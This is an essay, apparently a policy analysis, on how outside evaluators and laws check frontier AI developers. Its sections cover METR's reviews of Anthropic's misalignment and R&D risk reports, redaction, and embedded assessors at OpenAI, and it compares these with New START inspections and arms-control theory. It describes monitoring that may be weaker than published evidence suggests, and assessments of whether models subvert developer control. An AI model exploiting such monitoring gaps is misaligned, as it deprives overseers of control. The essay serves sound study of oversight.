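California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes any part outside evaluators played. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Developers must also give the state information that the public doesn't get. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and they send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, but the law doesn't require anyone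 to compare the redacted text with the full one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, including on redaction. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could presumably read what a developer had redacted from its published documents.

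The EU relies more on confidential access. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their framework and a detailed report on each of their most powerful models. They only have to publish summaries, and only where publication would help people assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The AI Office checks compliance and can demand documents, test models itself and fine developers.

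### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies tell the public. It scores them on 100 indicators, each covering one thing a company could disclose, such as the size of its training data or how it enforces its usage policy. The researchers asked each company to report on its own practices. Six companies, including Anthropic, had no usable report, so the researchers collected public information about them instead. Companies could respond and clarify their practices.

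| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, the two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

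The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. New indicators may explain part of the fall, and part of the earlier rise came from a new method that let companies disclose information in reports written for the index. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs gave figures for its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

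Scores varied widely among companies that release weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They disclosed many test results, but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. The scores predate SB 53, which should lead companies to publish more about catastrophic risk but will do little for the other subjects. The index also counts what a company discloses without checking that it is true, and a developer could score well by accurately describing poor precautions.

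### What Anthropic claimed, and what METR could read

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July 2026. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, though it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

Anthropic based its argument on eight claims, including that its models probably could not do much harm without anyone noticing, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some misalignment existed. These claims partly back each other up, because a catastrophe would require a model to have harmful aims, be able to act on them unnoticed, and get past the safeguards.

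The public version is long and in places unflattering. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, credits Anthropic with disclosing much that it did not have to. For example, the company disclosed that it had often exposed its models' reasoning text to grading in training, which OpenAI tries to avoid. It also disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders could not test Model 2, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

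METR could also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. In the resulting *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

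Anyone who reads only that the risk is "low" also needs to know the grounds for that rating. An outsider can partly check models' capabilities by testing the ones Anthropic has released, but can't check its safeguards or training in the same way. A conclusion based on limited capabilities also stops being valid as models improve, so the public would need a new assessment for each generation.

### Why the withheld evidence was less reassuring

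The withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring.

Redacting a report for security can mislead readers even when the company acts in good faith. Suppose a company tests its monitoring on 20 examples and it works on 14. The company publishes the 14 successes and one failure, but withholds the other five failures because they would show an attacker how to avoid detection. Readers see a success rate of 93% (14 of 15), when the true rate is 70%. Failures are often more useful to an attacker than successes, so honest redaction will tend to make safeguards look better than they are.

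A reviewer can correct for this without revealing the examples. Jurkovic and colleagues told readers that the missing evidence pointed to weaker monitoring, which is probably the most useful information in the review for anyone who cannot see that evidence. But readers still cannot judge how much weaker the monitoring was, or whether they would have interpreted the examples the same way.

METR's review was also limited because METR worked only from Anthropic's report. It could find gaps in the argument, but not facts that Anthropic had left out of both the public and internal versions. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but made no redactions. METR says it changed some wording and details of method during Anthropic's review, but none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company blocks a review, the public may never hear about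 it.

In an earlier review, METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that readers of the summary would probably have missed. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because newer evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate that work.

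METR published both that review and a second one, which covered the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Readers could see what the company first wrote and what it wrote after an outsider objected. If METR had published only the second review, Anthropic's original evidence would have looked better than it was.

### More access brought more redaction

For its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. Seeing both lets a reviewer judge whether the missing passages matter. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential access for a study of the AI agents they used internally, and each approved which non-public facts METR could publish. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that, except where noted,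 the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's next large study at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw extensive non-public data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

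METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, including some that were awkward for Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR also had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

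The public learned METR's verdict and roughly what kind of evidence was missing, but could not repeat the reasoning. This matters more because the evidence was unclear. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another scientist might reach a different conclusion from the same data.

Before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, set out a standard for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, which also lets other scientists tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thinks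 METR's report on the AI agent attack on Hugging Face came fairly close to this standard, though METR did not publish its prompts or code.

Cotra also argues for publishing on the grounds that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. She says they need enough detail to copy a method and test it on their own models. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, which is to avoid helping competitors develop AI faster. Both aims are reasonable, and a company could serve both by publishing details of its safeguards while withholding details of how it speeds up research. But the two kinds of detail are hard to separate when, as in this assessment, the speed of the research is itself the risk.

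### METR at Anthropic, and four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the company's arrangement with METR. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

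| Assessor | Team or duration | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk teams |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would be able to tell |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception |
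| METR, at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run, and OpenAI's monitoring |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Researchers working with OpenAI's staff | The internal workings of models during training |

METR has broader access at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI. At OpenAI, each assessor works on an agreed subject, and the company chose the training run METR will study, though METR sets its own priorities within it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee that OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.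 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

These restrictions limit what assessors can discover as well as what they can publish. An assessor who reads only the records she requests will find problems she already suspected. She might learn of others from casual conversations and internal messages. OpenAI has a legitimate worry about sharing employees' messages, which contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the programme, though welcome, does not meet that promise.

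Anthropic and OpenAI can both seek redactions to what their outside reviewers publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls within a category, so the categories limit it less than they seem to. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to let it discuss the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the arrangement.

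Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it, such as an engineer's remark that the company skipped a test, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also gives the company a say over some of the most useful evidence.

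OpenAI can also request a delay before an assessor publishes. A delay makes sense when a report describes an exploitable flaw, as with software flaws, but less sense when the report finds that the company ran too few tests, because attackers can't use that finding.

### Who pays, and who can end it

Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR has its own funding, and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. When it works at Anthropic, it uses Anthropic's equipment and office space. Anthropic has also taken on Accenture, a consultancy, as an evaluator. Payment matters more for a commercial firm like this because it would normally hope to keep a client.

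Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. It will publish some findings, but its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it's still awkward for an assessor to examine a company that recently considered buying it.

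Some of METR's ties are social rather than financial. In September, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly concluded that it is not. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. But few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know one another. METR's critical findings in October and November are some evidence that the ties have not made it timid.

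Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and no law obliges the company to keep METR in its offices. OpenAI can let its pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce lapse after four months or six weeks. The main restraint on either company is embarrassment. Ejecting an evaluator shortly before a critical report would attract a lot of attention, but offering narrower terms next time would attract much less.

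### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. Both see internal records over a long period and can ask follow-up questions. They may notice changes between reports that an annual visitor, who sees what the company has prepared, might miss.

Bank examiners have legal powers and protections that METR lacks. Federal law lets examiners of national banks inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank cannot pick a friendlier examiner or ask the current one to leave, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. National banks must also pay fees for their supervision, so they can't punish a critical examiner by withholding money. If Anthropic refused METR a document,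 METR's strongest response would be to say so in public.

METR does better than bank examiners on disclosure. Examiners' reports are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review that April. The supervisors had access and legal powers, but the bank still failed. Because the warnings were secret, depositors and other outsiders could not press the bank to act on them sooner.

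AI evaluators could have an examiner's powers and still publish. A law could give them a right of entry, fund them through a levy on developers, and let a regulator decide disputed redactions. Austrian courts must now make similar decisions about what a credit agency can keep secret. The regulator would need technical staff. New York's new office might be a natural place to try this because its parent department already examines banks. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

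### The auditors due by 31 December

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

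An auditor normally compares what a company does with a standard, but the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will be checking. Appointing them early does give them time to learn how each company works. Cotra doubts that audits are what the field most needs now, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. On this view, better evidence should come first, and strict auditing can come later.

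It is also unclear how much the auditors will add to existing arrangements. OpenAI already presents its four embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. If each company can choose the subject, the method and the assessor, outsiders will struggle to compare the results. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. A common standard could solve this problem for internal controls, such as who must approve a release. The public would learn more if auditors also had to publish their findings and describe what the company had made them leave out.

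## New START: what two nuclear rivals showed each other

METR needs Anthropic's permission to work in Anthropic's offices. By contrast, the United States and Russia each had a legal right to inspect the other's missile bases under New START, a nuclear arms treaty they signed in April 2010. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, and they used that right for almost nine years.

New START covered strategic weapons, which are broadly those that can reach another continent. Each side had seven years to get within these limits.

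| What the treaty limited | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 |
| Missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 |

A missile counts as deployed when it sits in a working launcher. The limit of 800 stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly load. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons.

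The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains the counting rules. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it can carry many, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers and a true count would have been zero. For missiles, the two sides counted the warheads actually on board. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that an earlier treaty, START, had assigned a number of warheads to each launcher, so counting launchers gave only an upper limit. The new rule was more accurate, but inspectors had to check the missiles in person.

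### How each side checked the other

Each government had to report its weapons within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and update the figures every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Between updates, the two sides sent each other 43 types of notification, according to a State Department presentation. A government had five days to report that a missile had been taken out of its silo for maintenance. It had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which helped the other side follow the move by satellite.

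Every missile and bomber had a permanent number, which its owner reported and inspectors could read. This made it harder to pass off one missile as another or to slip an undeclared one into a base.

Each side promised not to blind or jam the other's satellites and not to hide weapons from them, although it could keep its usual covers and shelters at missile bases. The two governments also shared some of the measurements that missiles transmit during test flights, for up to five launches a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes this as a way to build confidence, since neither side needed the data to check the treaty's limits.

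Satellites can count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty also let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. Both used all 18 in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2019 they had made 294 inspections and exchanged 17,516 notifications, or about six a day (Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*).

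Inspectors could catch cheating without opening every missile. Suppose Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and American inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random. They would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one altered missile within a year, and a 96% chance within three years.

### One inspection

The following example uses the treaty's procedures, which the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out in part. American inspectors visit a Russian base where the Russians say one missile carries three warheads and a decoy.

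1. The team lands at an agreed airport. The Russians examine its equipment, which includes tape measures, flashlights and 100 tamper-proof seals, and can impound anything that might serve another purpose.
2. Within four hours of arriving, the team leader names the base. An hour later at most, the base must stop moving missiles and large containers off the site, and nobody may start adding or removing warheads.
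3. At the base, the team chooses a missile. Inspectors check the silo's position with a satellite receiver that the Russians supply, then watch from no more than 50 metres away as the crew opens the silo.
4. The crew takes the front section, which holds the warheads, to a closed room. The inspectors check beforehand that the room contains no other warheads, and they watch or seal its exits. Out of their sight, the crew puts a cover over each object.
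5. Each inspector has up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from within five metres. The inspectors count four covered objects.
6. The Russians must satisfy the team that the fourth object isn't nuclear. They can do this with a neutron detector, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. If the average of two readings is no higher than a threshold based on the natural background, the object passes.
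7. The team records the result. If it has doubts about an object or a building, it can ask for a photograph, which a Russian escort takes with a Russian camera.

The detector could show only that an object was not a warhead. Nobody had to prove that the other three objects were warheads, because the treaty counted every re-entry vehicle (the casing that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere), whether or not it was nuclear. Both sides therefore avoided the much harder problem of confirming that a warhead is real without revealing its design.

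### What stayed secret, and from whom

| Information | What the other government got | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Total missiles, bombers and warheads | Updates every six months | The totals |
| Positions of silos and plans of bases | Coordinates and diagrams | Nothing, unless both governments agreed |
| Number on each missile | Yes | Nothing, unless both governments agreed |
| Warheads on one missile | The declared number, and a chance to check it | Nothing, unless the owner published it or both agreed |
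| Design of a warhead | Nothing | Nothing |

New START therefore required much less openness than publication would. The two governments showed each other a narrow set of facts, and each had to accept the same kinds of inspections it wanted to make of the other. Most of the restrictions on publication kept the information from third parties, since the rival already had it.

Some secrets made both sides safer. A submarine at sea can survive a surprise attack because the enemy doesn't know where it is, so its owner has less reason to fire first in a crisis. For the same reason, the treaty left submarines and mobile missiles free to move.

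Russia complained that it could not verify that the United States was unable to return converted launchers to nuclear use. The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be permanent.

### How the exchanges stopped

The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. They kept exchanging data even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reports a total of 23,609 notifications by 7 April. At the latest exchange, the United States had 1,515 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,474. Both were within the limit, though this doesn't show that either would have built more without a treaty.

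In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. He said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It then withheld its own six-monthly data, notifications and missile-test data and stopped Russian inspections, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

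The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for a year if the United States did too, but his offer would not have restored inspections. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In August a source told a Russian newspaper that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

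On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Neither the United States nor Russia has announced a return to the New START exchanges. A separate 1988 agreement requires the two countries to warn each other before launching a long-range missile, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe that agreement.

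### Why arms control is rare

An arms race costs both sides a great deal, and they could often reach a similar balance for less money by agreeing on limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries rarely agree because inspectors checking for cheating may also learn things that would help their own side win a war. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, insufficient because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors look everywhere.

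A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough that a country expects to lose by cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little else that the inspecting country prefers keeping the deal to exploiting what it has learned, which is the security requirement. If ensuring compliance takes more monitoring than security allows, no deal with inspections can work.

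We can illustrate this with invented numbers and a much simpler model than theirs. Country B promises not to arm, and country A monitors it. Let *m* be the chance that A catches B cheating. B gains 60 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if A catches it, so B complies when

40*m* ≥ 60(1 − *m*), or *m* ≥ 60%.

The deal is worth 40 to A. Inspections also teach A about B's defences, and the better the monitoring, the more A could gain by attacking. If that gain is 50*m*, A keeps the deal when

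50*m* ≤ 40, or *m* ≤ 80%.

Any level of monitoring from 60% to 80% will then work. If B keeps more of its secrets at the places A must inspect, A's gain from attacking might be 80*m*, and the most monitoring B can safely allow falls to 50%.

| Invented case | Least monitoring for compliance | Most that security allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few other secrets at the sites | 60% | 80% | Deal with inspections |
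| Many other secrets at the sites | 60% | 50% | No deal |
| Many other secrets, but cheating gains B only 20 | 33% | 50% | Deal with inspections |
| Many other secrets, but A's satellites alone catch 65% of cheating | 60% | 50% | Deal without inspections |

The third case could describe a treaty that allows each side a hundred weapons. A few hidden weapons would matter less than under a complete ban, so the treaty would need less monitoring. In the last case, A doesn't need B's cooperation, and B reveals nothing that A couldn't already see.

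In Coe and Vaynman's full model, the two countries bargain repeatedly, an attempt to arm may fail, and B can expel the inspectors before it starts arming. In this model, the two countries could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, no matter how tempting it was to cheat, because B could safely accept as much monitoring as A needed.

### Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq hid parts of its programmes for years, but had suspended them by 1996. It still obstructed inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it had something to hide.

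Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons and guarding him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime.

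This is good evidence about Saddam's motives, but Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off the 2003 war would not have happened. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and their head, Hans Blix, reported in January that Iraq had given them access to every site they wanted to see. The inspectors found no stockpiles, and the United States invaded in March anyway. Coe and Vaynman could answer that Iraq had not accepted such inspections permanently. Even so, the invasion suggests that more openness might not have satisfied Washington.

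### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report it. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of that.

Britain opposed such inspections partly because its military stores were dangerously low. It had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and a minister warned that inspections would show France how little the guarantee was worth. Secrecy protected Britain, but it withheld information that France had good reason to want.

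The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but limited missile launchers in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which let each side count launchers without inspections. This is only part of the explanation, because American satellites had photographed the Soviet Union since 1960, though they improved greatly afterwards. Coe and Vaynman also note that the freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which gave it another reason to refuse in 1964.

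Their best case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials later nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The officials decided the United States couldn't accept it either, because the inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft and radar.

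A Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the similar SS-25, which it allowed. The two sides settled for an X-ray device, designed by the Americans, that measured only part of each missile inside its closed container as it left the factory. This was enough to tell the two missiles apart without revealing the SS-25's technical details.

By August 1986, Soviet political leaders had also come to believe that much of the military's secrecy was hiding incompetence. At a Politburo meeting that month, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors of conventional forces in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him. Kantrowitz worried that secrecy was hiding incompetence in American programmes too.

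### Is the obstacle monitoring, or politics?

Other scholars think the main obstacle is domestic politics, or that countries use treaties to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents can block a treaty only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous. They add that even a country that wants superiority should prefer to negotiate for it, because an arms race is more expensive. But this second argument assumes that both sides expect the same outcome from an arms race. If each expects to win, they may find no limits that both will accept.

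The end of New START supports both views. Putin's complaint about the bomber bases fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since he presented inspectors as a threat to the bases. But Ukraine and its allies could already see those bases from space, and counting warheads would hardly have helped anyone attack them. Russia had also accepted the same inspections for years, so the war and its wish to pressure Washington probably mattered more than any fear of inspectors. The two governments did not arrange to exchange totals after the treaty expired, although doing so would have revealed very little.

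The gap in warhead numbers seems to be the first obstacle to a treaty with China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). President Donald Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". The two sides have not yet started arguing about inspections.

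### Does secrecy make rivals assume the worst?

When military planners can't see what a rival has, they tend to prepare for the most it might have. In the late 1950s American analysts thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Soviet leaders encouraged the exaggeration. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. By then the United States was already expanding its own missile force. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown Americans were "harboring fears we didn't need to harbor".

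Iraq is another example. In 2002, American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had little direct evidence, partly because Iraq was good at concealment, as the agencies knew.

Russia may now be making assumptions of the same kind. Mamrov (2026) reports in *Гатилов* that in July 2026 Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said the United States was ready to put stored warheads back into service quickly and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Under New START, Russia could have looked for such changes in the next set of data and checked a few missiles. Russia can still see the silos and aircraft by satellite, but not how many warheads are on the missiles.

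But more openness would not always have reduced tension. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States knew it was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Some historians think this helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put missiles in Cuba the following year. Secrecy had protected a weak Soviet force for a while, though it also frightened the Americans into building more weapons.

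A country with few nuclear weapons has the most to lose from showing where they are, because an enemy might hope to destroy them all at once. That is a good reason for China to hide the positions of its mobile missiles, but not necessarily their number, since a government can publish a total without revealing any targets. In 2010 the United States released the size of its whole nuclear stockpile, 5,113 warheads, though other countries have no way to check such a figure.

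## Checking a nuclear warhead, or an AI training run, without seeing the design

New START's inspectors never had to confirm that a warhead was real, but a treaty that limited stored warheads or required countries to dismantle warheads would make that check necessary. Suppose Russia promised to dismantle 100 warheads and brought 100 sealed containers to a plant that American inspectors were watching. If 20 held fakes, Russia would keep 20 real warheads while appearing to comply. Opening the containers would expose any fakes, but it would also show the inspectors how Russia builds its warheads.

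### Why warhead designs are secret

Nuclear powers hide their warhead designs from rivals, who might find weaknesses in them, and from anyone who wants to build a first bomb. Part of this secrecy is a legal duty under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the five nuclear powers it recognises from helping any country without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, employs people from many countries without nuclear weapons. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this duty therefore limits what a nuclear power may show the agency. Even if the United States and Russia trusted each other with their designs, they could not share them with an international inspector.

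In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how much protection this secrecy gives. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists in this "Nth Country Experiment" could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They finished their design in December 1966. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

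The physicists had some advantages. They were among the best young physicists in the country, they could use Livermore's computers, and, unlike the scientists of the Second World War, they knew that a bomb was possible. Still, the design took about three person-years, and getting the material would have been much harder. The laboratory estimated that a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants to make enough plutonium. These would cost $60 million to build, roughly $600 million in today's money, and need several hundred people to run them.

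The National Security Archive concludes that access to fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes, is still the main barrier to getting a bomb, but it also thinks designs deserve special protection. Muth, in *Open-Source Nukes*, wants governments to guard the material but publish tested designs for basic fission bombs. Muth argues that secrecy mainly pushes countries such as North Korea into dangerous experiments near populated areas, and calls this a minority position.

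The experiment supports the first half of Muth's argument better than the second. It showed that design secrecy delays a capable team by only a few years, but a published design would save a less capable team more time. The bomb Dobson and Selden designed was too big for a missile, and they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. A government that wanted a missile warhead or a hydrogen bomb would still have to experiment, so publishing a basic design might not prevent many of the dangerous tests that worry Muth.

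### A green light or a red light

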